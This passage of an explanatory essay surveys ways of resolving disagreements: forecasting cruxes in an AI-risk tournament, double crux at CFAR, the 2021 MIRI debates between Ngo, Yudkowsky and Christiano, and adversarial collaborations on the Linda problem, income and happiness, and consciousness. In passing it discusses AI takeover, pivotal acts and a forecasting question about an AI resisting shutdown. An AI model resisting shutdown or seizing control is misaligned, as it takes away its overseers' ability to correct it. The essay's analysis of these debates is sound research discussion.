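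Information is lost quickly along a chain of evidence. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true and would settle U, but nobody can check it before 2030. A checkable sign that matches the claim 80% of the time, whichever way it points, carries 28% of the information. If people can check only a second sign, which matches the first 80% of the time, they get just under 10%, and a third such link leaves about 3%.

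Several near-term questions together might still be more informative than any one of them. Adding up their separate values would not show how much more, because two questions may largely overlap or may be informative only in combination. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask participants how they would react to several surprising outcomes at once, so their figures apply to one question at a time.

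### Measuring the gap between two people

VOI measures how much one person expects an answer to change their mind. Two people could both learn a lot from the answer to a question and still disagree as much as before. The value of discrimination (VOD) measures whether an answer would bring their views closer together.

Rosenberg and colleagues first measure the present gap by asking what each person would gain, in log score, by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. They add the two gains. For probabilities a and b, the sum simplifies to

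Gap(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a) = (a − b) × log[odds(a)/odds(b)]

where odds(a) is a/(1 − a). VOD is the present gap minus the gap they expect after learning the answer to C:

VOD = Gap now − [w × Gap if C + (1 − w) × Gap if not C]

The two people usually disagree about how likely C is, so the weight w has to be a compromise. Rosenberg and colleagues multiply the two people's odds on C, take the square root and convert the result to a probability. A crux is convergent if its VOD is positive and divergent if it is negative. Dividing VOD by the present gap gives VOD as a percentage of its maximum.

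In one example, Alice gives a 1% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and Bob gives 40%. Alice gives a 1% chance that AI will cause "transformative" economic growth by 2030 (claim C), and Bob gives 44%. Both would put the risk of extinction at 90% if C were true.

| | Alice's forecast | Bob's forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1% | 40% | 0.710 |
| If the growth happens | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| If it does not | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.005 |

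The compromise probability for C is 8.2%, so the expected gap is 0.082 × 0 + 0.918 × 0.005, or just under 0.005. VOD is therefore 0.705, which is 99.3% of the maximum. Alice and Bob agree about what the growth would mean, and their disagreement is almost entirely about whether it will happen.

However, both would end up at 90% or both below 1%, rather than meeting in the middle. Each also expects the other to be the one who moves. Alice's probabilities imply that Bob's forecast after the answer will average 1.6%, close to her present 1%, while Bob's imply that hers will average 39.7%, close to his 40%. Both can therefore look forward to the answer with confidence, which may help explain why opponents sometimes agree to a test.

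A question can be a convergent crux even if one of its possible answers would widen the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues give a second example in which Alice is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) is coming and puts the risk of doom at 60%. Bob puts both AGI and doom at 1%, but he would agree with her 60% if AGI arrived, so its arrival would close the gap completely. If AGI didn't arrive, the gap would grow from 1.28 to about 1.5, because Bob would fall to 0.4% and Alice would stay at 60%. With the two outcomes weighted equally, VOD is about 0.52.

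A question that matters to only one person tends to do worse. For example, the forecaster at 20% might be paired with someone at 1% who also gives her question about self-copying AI a 35% chance but would stay at 1% whatever the answer. The expected gap between them stays at exactly 19 percentage points. The question is still a good crux for her, but it is slightly divergent for the pair, with a VOD of about −0.006, because the log measure gives extra weight to the case in which she moves further away.

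### What "if regulation passes" means

Both measures rely on conditional forecasts, which are answers to questions such as "If C happens by 2030, what is your probability of U?" People can interpret such a question as being about the effect C would have if the rest of the world stayed the same (the all-else-equal reading), or about what they would believe on learning that C had happened, including anything this implied about the rest of the world (the all-things-considered reading).

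AI regulation shows why the difference matters. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a law might reduce the risk, but its passage might also be a sign that AI has become alarming enough to force politicians to act. Someone could welcome the law and still become more worried on hearing that it had passed.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI looks alarming by 2030, and that otherwise it looks mild. If it looks alarming, the risk of catastrophe is 50% without regulation and 40% with it. If it looks mild, the risk is 5% without regulation and 4% with it. Regulation therefore cuts the risk by a fifth in either case. Suppose also that the government regulates in 80% of the alarming cases and 10% of the mild ones. A person who learned only that the government had regulated AI should still raise her forecast of catastrophe from 16% to 32%, because AI would be much more likely to be the alarming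 kind.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude from participants' comments that most gave all-things-considered forecasts. One concerned participant wrote that they would lower their forecast to about 25% if humanity survived a year of economic growth above 15%. Their reasoning was that such growth would mean AGI had arrived and had not killed everyone within that year, not that growth itself protects anyone.

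This is the right reading for VOI, which measures what people expect to learn. But it means outsiders can't use the forecasts to choose policies. If the median forecast rises on the condition that a law passes, the law may still be good.

Two people who read the question the same way may still imagine different events. Rosenberg and colleagues consider the question of whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system that defies powerful governments, while a skeptic may picture a harmless incident that only technically counts as a "yes". Their conditional forecasts will then differ partly because they imagine different incidents, and learning the answer may narrow their disagreement less than a shared crux should. Precise criteria help, but they cannot specify everything about the world in which the event takes place.

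### Why ideal reasoners would not need a crux

A theorem by Robert Aumann makes it puzzling that such disagreements last at all. Suppose two people start with the same prior probabilities (those they hold before seeing any evidence), then see different evidence and each work out a new probability for some event. If both are rational and their new probabilities are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

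To prove this, let M be everything that is common knowledge between them. Several states of the first person's evidence may be compatible with M, but she would arrive at the same number, q, in each of them, because otherwise her number would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event given M alone is an average over those states, so it is also q. The same reasoning for the second person gives his number, r. They started with the same priors, so there is only one probability given M, and q must equal r.

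The theorem doesn't require people to share evidence or reasons. Their estimates only need to be common knowledge, so ideal reasoners could agree without finding a crux. When two people still disagree after comparing forecasts, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic and adds that people may find it hard to make their honest estimates common knowledge.

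Both problems apply to the 2023 study. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the skeptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the record of more intelligent species, such as humans, driving others to extinction. These starting points work much like different priors, and no event before 2030 is likely to show which is better. The participants could discuss each other's forecasts, but this is much weaker than common knowledge that both sides are rational and sincere. Some participants thought the other camp had misunderstood their arguments or got the facts wrong.

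One skeptic did adjust to the others' forecasts, commenting, "Doubling forecast in light of most people being above me." The skeptic's final forecast was 0.02%, a thousandth of the concerned group's median.

If two people have different priors, they can share all their evidence and still disagree. Their search for a double crux may then end at a basic assumption that neither can test. They may also divide the world differently, whereas Aumann's theorem assumes that both use the same set of possibilities. Molly imagines Arjun and Bernice considering two questions about how institutions would handle different crises. Arjun thinks about general institutional competence, so once he knows one answer, the other tells him little, while Bernice thinks about government effectiveness separately for each crisis and needs both answers.

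Giving Arjun and Bernice the same list of questions would produce comparable numbers, but could miss the concept that links Arjun's answers. Molly suggests that each should also forecast the questions the other considers important. They could then see whether they disagree about how likely the events are, how much each one matters, or how the events are connected.

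## Double crux in practice

Before Arjun and Bernice can forecast the questions that matter to each other, each has to work out what would change their own mind. Many people have never asked themselves this. CFAR built double crux partly to help with it, and according to Duncan Sabien, its instructors were already teaching the technique when he joined in October 2015.

Sabien described his 2016 explanation of double crux for CFAR as "less of a cake and more of a folk recipe". He thought the instructions for finding cruxes were the weakest part, because the search involved "some form of magic" that CFAR had not yet pinned down. He also included the steps from the workshop handbook, but warned that they had holes because CFAR had designed them to go with an hour-long lecture and several exercises.

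The technique is demanding for both people, who must each be able to think "I might be the one who's wrong", assume that the other has real reasons, believe that the question has an answer and want to know it. In what CFAR calls the strong version, both have agreed to work this way, while in the weak version only one of them knows the technique and tries to steer the conversation. Sabien warned that an angry opponent who hears "let's talk about the underlying reasons for our beliefs" may suspect a trap.

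### The steps

The handbook procedure has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. A difference in confidence counts, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Make it concrete by defining terms and choosing a test case, preferably one about what to do. "Is AI dangerous?" might become "Should this company release its new model before outsiders have tested it?"
3. Look for double cruxes. Each person can list their own cruxes first and then compare, or the two can search together by saying what would make them drop a belief.
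4. Check the result. Each person imagines learning that the crux is true, then that it is false, and notices whether their opinion would really move.
5. Repeat, with the crux as the new disagreement.

People who can't explain why they believe something may find it more useful to describe the future they expect and look for their reasons in that description. CFAR also recommends writing claims down, so that neither person can change the wording without the other noticing.

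Eli Tyre, who has taught double crux more than anyone else at CFAR, later reduced the search for a double crux to four moves. *The Basic Double Crux pattern* illustrates them with a deliberately silly example in which Barbra thinks nobody should drink tea and Alex thinks more people should. A facilitator asks Barbra for her reason, which is that tea causes cancer, and repeats it back to check that he has understood. He asks whether she would accept tea if it didn't cause cancer, and she says yes. He then asks Alex whether tea causes cancer and whether he would turn against it if it did. Alex answers no to the first question and yes to the second, so the claim about cancer is a double crux.

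Real conversations rarely go this smoothly. Each move can take fifteen minutes, and Tyre prefers to set aside at least four hours. Most of that time goes to handling defensiveness and translating one person's ideas into terms the other can use.

The moves can also produce a crux that doesn't help. One person who tried them disagreed with a partner about whether advertising was bad overall. Their crux was how bad advertising's harms were, which met the definition but mostly restated the disagreement. The person thought it would have helped to find several cruxes and choose the most substantial.

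### Ngo and Yudkowsky look for a crux

In September 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hosted a series of text conversations about AI risk and later published the logs. Nate Soares moderated the first, between Ngo and Yudkowsky. All three talked about cruxes, although they weren't following CFAR's steps. Tyre's four moves still fit the conversation well enough to show where it got stuck.

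Yudkowsky thought that aligning advanced AI would be extremely difficult. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo was more hopeful, partly because he expected AIs to eventually do most of the work. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to solve alignment would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail, so it would already be extremely dangerous. Ngo answered, "Okay, this seems like a crux on my end."

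Ngo claimed that AI could help solve alignment before it became able and inclined to take over the world. This was a crux for him, and Yudkowsky disagreed. To find out whether it was also a crux for Yudkowsky, Ngo asked about a closely related idea, that AI could understand the world much better than people while being much less "agentic", or less driven to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky said that if this were true, he would "certainly have learned very new and very exciting facts about intelligence". This implies that his theory would change, but not necessarily that he would become more hopeful.

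His later answers help explain why. Yudkowsky believed that humanity could survive only if whoever first built a sufficiently powerful AI used it for a "pivotal act", an action that would stop everyone else from building one that destroys the world. He accepted that a superhuman AI mathematician might not be agentic. He said he would immediately favor that research if proving theorems could save the world, but he knew of no theorem that would.

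Ngo could therefore have convinced Yudkowsky that an AI mathematician was safe without changing his conclusion. Like the husband considering the used car, Yudkowsky had to be convinced of two things, that people could build an AI safely and that the same AI could do enough to prevent catastrophe. He called the hope that less dangerous uses of AI could save the world "a big ol' crux of mine". The combined claim is probably the closest thing to a double crux between them, though Ngo objected that thinking in terms of pivotal acts "builds in doom by default".

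Soares proposed a different crux: whether an AI capable of a pivotal act would use its outputs to steer the future unless people made a major effort to align it. Ngo agreed that this was a crux if the act was alignment research, but not for all pivotal acts, and not necessarily for most. Soares had asked Ngo and Yudkowsky not to get sidetracked by his question, and Yudkowsky did not answer it.

They spent much of the remaining time on why an AI that does science might be more dangerous than one that proves theorems. Yudkowsky pointed out that a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and may have to plan experiments, which means working out how to cause particular effects. Ngo thought that an AI could have a little of this ability without having a lot, depending on its training. Yudkowsky thought the underlying skill would carry over, and said that nobody can train an AI to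 drive red cars very well without also giving it the basic ability to drive blue ones.

After more than three hours that day, Ngo and Yudkowsky had made their disagreement much more specific, but they had not agreed on a crux or a test. Yudkowsky doubted that he could convey his view of intelligence by talking, and thought people might need something like homework exercises to grasp it. In a further conversation, they discussed whether AI would rapidly improve itself. Ngo also wrote out his own position in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, explaining that he had spent much of the debate "poking Eliezer about his views".

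### Yudkowsky and Christiano settle for a bet

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disagreed about how suddenly AI would transform the world. In a 2018 essay, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. When they discussed the essay in September 2021, Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5% until AI killed everyone within seconds.

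This is a sharp disagreement about something observable, but it makes a poor bet. Christiano noted that Yudkowsky could hardly collect until just before the end of the world, so they needed a question that would resolve sooner.

Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky also discussed how large a jump AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had been, and Christiano asked Yudkowsky to picture how a graph of chess programs' strength over time would look. As new results came out, Yudkowsky commented on which view they favored. Christiano and Yudkowsky begin a later log with one that Yudkowsky called "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". He thought another result, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from very little play, would refute Christiano's view of modern AI if the report was true. Neither man had said beforehand how much such results should count as evidence.

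What they eventually found was a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high school students. Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), put the chance that an AI would earn a gold medal at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 at 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. Christiano measured the stakes in bits of "epistemic credit", using the ratio of the two forecasts:

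- if an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit
- if none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits

Christiano also said that a gold medal might change his other forecasts, for example by raising his probability of a hard takeoff, a very abrupt jump in AI's power, from 30% to 50%. Since his 30% had to be the weighted average of his possible later forecasts, a failure to win gold should have lowered it to about 28%. By the value of information measure, the contest was worth about 1.3% of the most he could learn about hard takeoff.

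He acknowledged that the bet would settle little. It mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. The two men favored similar methods for getting AI to prove theorems, and too few people had invested in the problem for there to be a trend to extrapolate. Other questions would have revealed more about the nature of intelligence or the smoothness of progress, but the two men "weren't able to pick out a disagreement on any of them".

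In the summer of 2025, Google and OpenAI announced that experimental models had each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A prediction market on the bet resolved in Yudkowsky's favor, and a commenter on Christiano's post reported that Christiano had confirmed the result. According to a comment quoted in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, evidently by Christiano, there had been confusion about whether the terms required the AI to exist before the 2025 contest or only by the end of that year.

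Christiano had said in advance that a gold without the hardest problems would move him in the same direction, but less far. AI won gold in roughly this way. Epoch AI wrote in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. So Yudkowsky earned his bit, but an outsider who thinks the result settles whether takeoff will be sudden is giving it more weight than either forecast supports. One reader of Christiano's post commented that they had "lost track" of the models behind the disagreement by the time the result came in.

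A similar issue came up when the AI researchers Rohin Shah and Connor Leahy compared their cruxes in December 2022. Jimenez (2023), in *Shah (DeepMind) and Leahy (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, summarizes Leahy as expecting sudden jumps, in which AI's abilities grow rapidly and its behavior departs far from what people intended. Two pairs reached the question of sudden change, which suggests it matters to the wider dispute, although all four people belonged to the same small field and knew its arguments.

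### Beliefs that rest on many reasons

Ngo and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a shared crux, as one would expect if Lewis (2017) is right. In *Contra double crux*, posted on LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus, he argued that reasonable people seldom have a single crux on a difficult subject, and that two people share one far less often. For example, his own doubts about God rest on many arguments. If someone persuaded him that the existence of evil was no evidence against God, he would probably stay fairly skeptical, and a believer who came to accept the argument from evil might keep believing for other reasons.

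One person's crux may also mean little to the other. Lewis had bet money with Carl Shulman, another researcher, on whether MIRI was doing good research. Losing would have changed Lewis's mind substantially, but he saw no reason to expect the same of Shulman. And many important disagreements are about degree. Someone who is 51% sure of a claim is closer to a person who is 49% sure than to one who is certain, even though only the person at 49% is on the other side of 50%.

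Lewis also proposed a way to check whether people's cruxes are real. If giving up C would make someone give up B, then she thinks B can be true only if C is, so

P(B) ≤ P(C)

Suppose a woman is 90% sure that a tax increase would be bad, and her crux is that it would cause a recession. If she gives the recession only a 60% chance, she must have other reasons for opposing the tax. Her numbers are inconsistent even under a looser definition of a crux, on which learning that there would be no recession would only lower her confidence to 50%. Her overall confidence that the tax increase would be bad could then be at most 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. Lewis predicted that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people trained in the technique would break his rule, and offered five-to-one odds on it.

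Lewis's most serious charge was that searching for one decisive issue can make people's beliefs worse. Two people may convince themselves that they have found such an issue, then settle it and agree, even though it deserved little weight. They become more confident and may be further from the truth. Lewis thought that anyone who finds a controversial belief resting on a single shaky claim should be alarmed and ask experts whether the claim matters that much.

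He preferred the way some good philosophers argue. Each person offers the considerations that most affect their confidence. They rank these by how much discussing each one might change someone's mind, start at the top, and move on when they stop learning much. They don't need to find a consideration that decides the matter for both of them.

In a reply beneath the essay, Tyre broadly agreed that double crux was hard to use and that people could make progress with a crux that mattered to only one of them. But he thought that disagreements depended on a single consideration more often than Lewis supposed, especially when two people with similar goals disagreed about what to do. A person may have many reasons to believe that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 meters per second squared, such as textbooks and school experiments, but they all become irrelevant if she learns that she is on the moon.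 Yudkowsky's belief that problem-solving skills carry over between fields may work the same way, because it affects how he judges almost any proposal for a safe AI.

Sabien answered that most people don't weigh evidence as carefully as Lewis assumed, and that their beliefs often rest mainly on one reason, with others added later for show. If so, double crux should work better for casual opinions than for the views of researchers who have spent years on AI risk.

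Another defense was that the exact definition matters less than the habits it encourages. Sabien had found that telling people to be curious and open-minded didn't produce good conversations, while asking them to look for cruxes often did. Tyre thought most of the value came from using parts of the technique in ordinary conversation, such as asking what would change one's own mind. He later said he only "half" agreed with people who cared about the habits and dismissed the full procedure. He wrote that it was "like magic" to follow a chain of double cruxes to the bottom, settle the last one and find that one's original opinion has changed.

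Lewis was not persuaded. He argued that if the benefit comes from good habits, people can learn them without the extra jargon, and that "look for key considerations" is clearer advice. Tyre's own practice partly supports Lewis. In *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, Tyre credits about 60% of the technique's power to being specific. He also sometimes uses another method, in which people write down all the key considerations and deal with them one at a time. This is close to what the philosophers Lewis describes do, and it seems a better fit for AI risk, where experts on both sides give many reasons.

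A reader of the handbook raised a simpler problem, having seen people who knew no medicine use double crux to discuss whether a surgeon was operating correctly. The reader thought they should have opened a textbook instead of searching their existing beliefs for something testable. Lewis also suspected that reading a book is often better than talking to someone who disagrees.

### Evidence from the workshops

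*Double Crux*, Sabien's chapter of the handbook, describes the technique as "preliminary/tentative" and says it "has yet to receive formal study". Most of the recorded support comes from people who teach or use it.

In the discussion of Lewis's essay, a CFAR staff member reported that 124 workshop participants had paired off, found a disagreement and tried the technique for about 20 minutes, with instructors on hand to help. Afterwards, 49% reported that they had found a double crux. Sabien had said he would value the technique highly if people could find one in 40% to 70% of disagreements, and would lean toward dropping it at 10% to 25%.

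Participants rated the value of their conversations at 7.8 out of 10 on average. Those who found a double crux gave 8.1, and the rest gave 7.6. Most of the satisfaction evidently didn't depend on finding one, which fits the view that the habits matter more. But the ratings don't measure whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate, and participants who paid for a workshop and enjoyed the company had reasons to rate generously. Lewis compared relying on such reports to trusting a chiropractor who says he can see his treatment working.

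CFAR also ran one informal comparison at a workshop. Two instructors taught half the group double crux in the usual way, while Sabien talked with the other half about how arguments go wrong and what a good one needs. By his account, the double crux group did noticeably better when both groups later tried to resolve disagreements. However, only that group had been told to turn disagreements into specific predictions or observations, and that instruction may explain its advantage. The instructors were also judging their own technique, and Sabien gave no scores.

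### What readers of a transcript can see

Readers of the 2021 logs can see which claims each person called a crux and which questions got no direct answer. MIRI fixed typos, clarified a few sentences and moved some messages, but removed nothing of substance except the names of people who wanted to stay anonymous. Readers can also see paraphrases being corrected, as when Ngo wrote in a summary that alignment techniques "will not be good enough" and Yudkowsky objected that this made failure sound certain. Ngo added "on our current trajectory", and Yudkowsky accepted the change. A listener at a staged debate might easily have remembered only the stronger claim.

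Yudkowsky asked readers not to describe anything he said to Ngo as his main argument, because he argues differently depending on what the other person finds hard to accept. A crux from their conversation therefore depends on what those two people believe. An outsider who doubts the danger for another reason may find nothing in the logs that addresses their doubt.

Publication can also make people less candid. Tyre observed that speakers in public are reluctant to admit a claim is a crux, since a casual listener may take the admission as an endorsement of the claim. A skeptic might hesitate to say "I'd support a ban if AI could do this" for fear that someone will quote only the first half. Editing offers some protection, but readers can't tell what it removed. *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* opens with Scott Alexander saying he assumed both men could edit the logs before releasing them.

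The published 2021 conversations leave out some of the reasoning behind them. Ngo and Yudkowsky had already discussed by email whether an AI could have obedience as a goal, and Yudkowsky avoided repeating explanations that he was working on separately with Ajeya Cotra. He was also reluctant to speculate in print about how someone might build artificial general intelligence. Most importantly, he didn't reveal which pivotal act he had in mind. He used tiny self-copying machines that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, as a stand-in, and said that his real choice would be easier to align. His disagreement with Ngo depends partly on how dangerous an AI must be to perform such an act, but readers can assess that danger only for the GPU example.

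## Adversarial collaboration in psychology and neuroscience

Ngo and Yudkowsky never found a test that both would accept. Rival psychologists have an easier job, because they can often run an experiment on the question they disagree about. In 1988, two such rivals published experiments they had designed together.

Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether people perform better when they help to set their own goals. Erez's experiments suggested that they do, while Latham's suggested that assigned goals work just as well. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they ran joint experiments to find out why their results differed. The results differed mainly because Erez's instructions had assigned goals curtly, while Latham's had explained the reasons for them. People who heard an explanation did about as well as people who had helped to set their goals.

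Kahneman had not heard of this work when he, Mellers and Hertwig presented adversarial collaboration as "a new method" in July 2001. After Locke told them about it, they conceded in an erratum that November that the method, "though good, is not new" (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001).

Kahneman came to the idea because he hated the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he complained that critics tend to caricature an opponent's position, refute the weakest argument in the caricature and declare total victory. He eventually stopped answering hostile papers. When two friends, Tom Gilovich and Vicki Medvec, published a finding about regret that conflicted with his own, he proposed a joint experiment instead. He had claimed that people kick themselves more over things they did than over things they failed to do, while they had found that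 old people spend more time regretting what they never did. Kahneman answered that this second kind of regret is wistful, not intense. He later said that "everyone was wrong", because the experiment showed that it is mostly wistful but can be intense.

### The 2001 protocol

His next collaboration, with Hertwig, was harder. Both men badly wanted to win and neither entirely trusted the other. Mellers and colleagues wrote their protocol afterwards, as a list of suggestions that would have made the experience better. At its core are an agreed first experiment with recorded predictions, one further experiment for each side, and a joint article. The other rules deal with what can go wrong along the way:

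1. Anyone tempted to attack a rival's paper should first propose joint research.
2. If the two sides disagree about unpublished data, the first study includes a replication.
3. Everyone accepts in advance that the first study will be inconclusive.
4. The arbiter settles disputes as they arise, and can write the introduction, the results and the agreed conclusions.
5. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other alone. The article then has to explain what happened.
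6. Everyone works to deadlines, because delay "is likely to breed discord".
7. The arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish, and warns editors that major revisions may be impossible.

The arbiter's right to publish with only one side matters most to an outsider. Without it, a side that disliked the result could prevent publication by withdrawing, and readers would see only the collaborations in which neither side withdrew.

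### Linda the bank teller

Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about a famous puzzle. Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people make this mistake, called the conjunction effect, because they judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller.

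Hertwig suspected that the effect came from the ambiguity of the word "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites everyone in either group, so people asked about "bank tellers and active feminists" may count every woman in either category. He proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which rules out this reading. He predicted that the effect would then disappear, while Kahneman predicted that it would remain.

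Mellers collected the data. Students estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fit a description. Different groups judged different descriptions, so no student could compare the estimates directly. The experiments varied how many other categories, such as schoolteachers, each student also judged.

| Average estimate, out of 100 women | "Bank tellers" | Joined with "and" | Joined with "and are" |
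|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: one other category | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Experiment 2: no other category | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Experiment 3: five other categories, ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first experiment supported Kahneman's prediction for the wording "and are". Both men had also expected the phrase "bank tellers who are feminists" to remove the effect, but it did not. A parallel story about a man named James produced no effect with any wording. Hertwig thought the extra category had distorted the answers, so he proposed a second experiment without it, and the effect vanished with "and are", as he had predicted. Kahneman then proposed a third experiment with five extra categories, and the effect appeared for both Linda and James.

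Each man's follow-up therefore came out in his favor. Kahneman later argued that researchers bias their work mainly at the design stage, by choosing experiments they sense will suit their theory. If the two had worked separately, each could have published a sound experiment that seemed to refute the other's view. A reader of the joint article sees both experiments and learns that the result depends on whether people judge Linda's category alone or alongside others.

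Kahneman and Hertwig agreed on that but disagreed about why. Kahneman thought the first and third experiments had conclusively refuted the theory about "and". He proposed that people who see a single item think more carefully about its wording, and suggested testing this by distracting them while they answer. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity had mattered less in those two experiments than he had thought, but he pointed to the effect of the extra categories. Between the second experiment and the third, the estimate for "bank tellers" fell from 21.4 to 14.3 while the estimate for "and are" hardly moved, so a researcher could apparently make the effect appear or disappear by choosing what else to ask.

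Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). They found the conjunction effect for Linda but not for James, and no support for Hertwig's theory about "and". The later evidence favors Kahneman on the original question, though he and Hertwig had not reached that verdict together.

### Income and happiness

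In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising well beyond $200,000. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) tried to explain how both results could be right. Mellers acted as facilitator, and Deaton did not take part.

The two studies measured happiness differently. Kahneman and Deaton used more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey with yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had felt worried during much of the previous day. Killingsworth prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their smartphones, typically three times a day, to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good".

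Kahneman and Killingsworth first agreed that both findings were valid and that the smartphone method was the better measure. If so, the plateau had to be hidden somewhere in Killingsworth's data. They guessed that it applied only to an unhappy minority, and calculated from the 2010 study that it should begin at around $100,000 after adjusting for inflation.

They found the plateau among people at the 15th percentile of happiness, who were less happy than about 85% of those with similar incomes. Their happiness rose with income up to $100,000 and then almost stopped rising. The slope fell from 1.90 to 0.34, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile, the slope hardly changed, going from 1.33 to 1.21. Among the happiest people, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it, which nobody had predicted.

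Kahneman and Deaton had missed this because most people gave the most cheerful answers available. At high incomes, the average score on the positive questions was 89% of the maximum. Killingsworth and colleagues compare the survey to a dementia test, which measures how impaired a patient is but not how clever healthy people are, because nearly all of them pass. Similarly, the Gallup questions could measure degrees of unhappiness but not degrees of happiness. Killingsworth's mistake was to look only at averages, in which the flattening among the unhappy and the acceleration among the very happy partly cancel out.

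This is close to what people hope for from a double crux. The two sides went from asking whether money buys happiness to asking for which people it does, and each side turned out to be partly right. They also acknowledged that they were lucky, writing that the match between the two studies was better than social scientists can reasonably expect. The effect is small, with median happiness differing by about five points on a 100-point scale between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000.

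Their paper is subtitled *A conflict resolved*, but not all researchers consider the question settled. Bennedsen (2024), in a different paper called *Income and emotional well-being*, argues that well-being levels off at around $200,000 a year. Kahneman and Killingsworth settled their own disagreement using one set of data, but other researchers may still interpret those data differently.

### Two theories of consciousness

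A much larger project was received more harshly. In 2018 a group that became the Cogitate Consortium began planning a test of two leading theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when regions toward the front of the brain broadcast it widely, in a sudden surge called ignition. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters expect to find the right kind of network mainly at the back of the brain.

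Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and registered their predictions publicly in advance, with criteria for passing and failing. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analyzed the data. They showed 256 people clear images of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were patients with electrodes inside their skulls. The team tuned its methods on a third of the sample and ran the final tests on the rest.

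Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, reported results on three questions:

| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Mainly at the back | The front must carry the information | The back revealed it well. The front revealed the type of image, but mostly not which way a face was turned |
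| What happens while an image stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The front surges when the image appears and again when it disappears | Activity at the back tracked the duration. The second surge at the front was generally missing |
| Which regions synchronize? | Regions at the back, throughout the experience | The front and specialized visual regions | No lasting synchrony within the back. Some between the front and early visual areas |

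In the patients with electrodes, for example, a computer program using activity at the back of the brain could identify with more than 95% accuracy whether someone was looking at a face or an object. With activity from the front, it reached about 70% accuracy, and only for a few tenths of a second.

Both theories passed some tests and failed other important ones. The missing second surge is a serious problem for workspace theory, and weak measurement is unlikely to explain it. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that the same frontal sites responded strongly when images appeared, and that other regions responded when the images disappeared. The missing synchrony is a similar problem for integrated information theory, since the theory ties consciousness to the connections within a network.

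But neither side had to give up its theory. Ferrante and colleagues explain that the mathematical core of each theory is hard to test, so they tested the theorists' claims about where in the brain that core operates. A theorist can revise those claims and keep the core. The consortium did not name a winner, and supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data.

Some of the fiercest objections came from outside the collaboration. As The New York Times (2025) reported, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who has his own theory, reviewed the paper for *Nature* in 2023 and doubted that it meaningfully tested either theory. He then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that attacked the experiment and called integrated information theory pseudoscience. Giulio Tononi, who developed that theory, and his colleagues replied that the letter "had much fervor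 and little fact". The psychologist Joel Snyder objected that other theories could have produced the same predictions.

The collaboration was designed to avoid this sort of fight, but its rules bound only the people who had signed up to them, and most of the field had not. Lau and Snyder may be right that two rivals can agree on a test that suits them both but fails to address the main question. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who admired the study, thought the most anyone could hope for was that "other people may change their minds".

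Tononi and other researchers have since planned another round. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that test the same two theories in mice and non-human primates.

### Choosing a fair measure of rigidity

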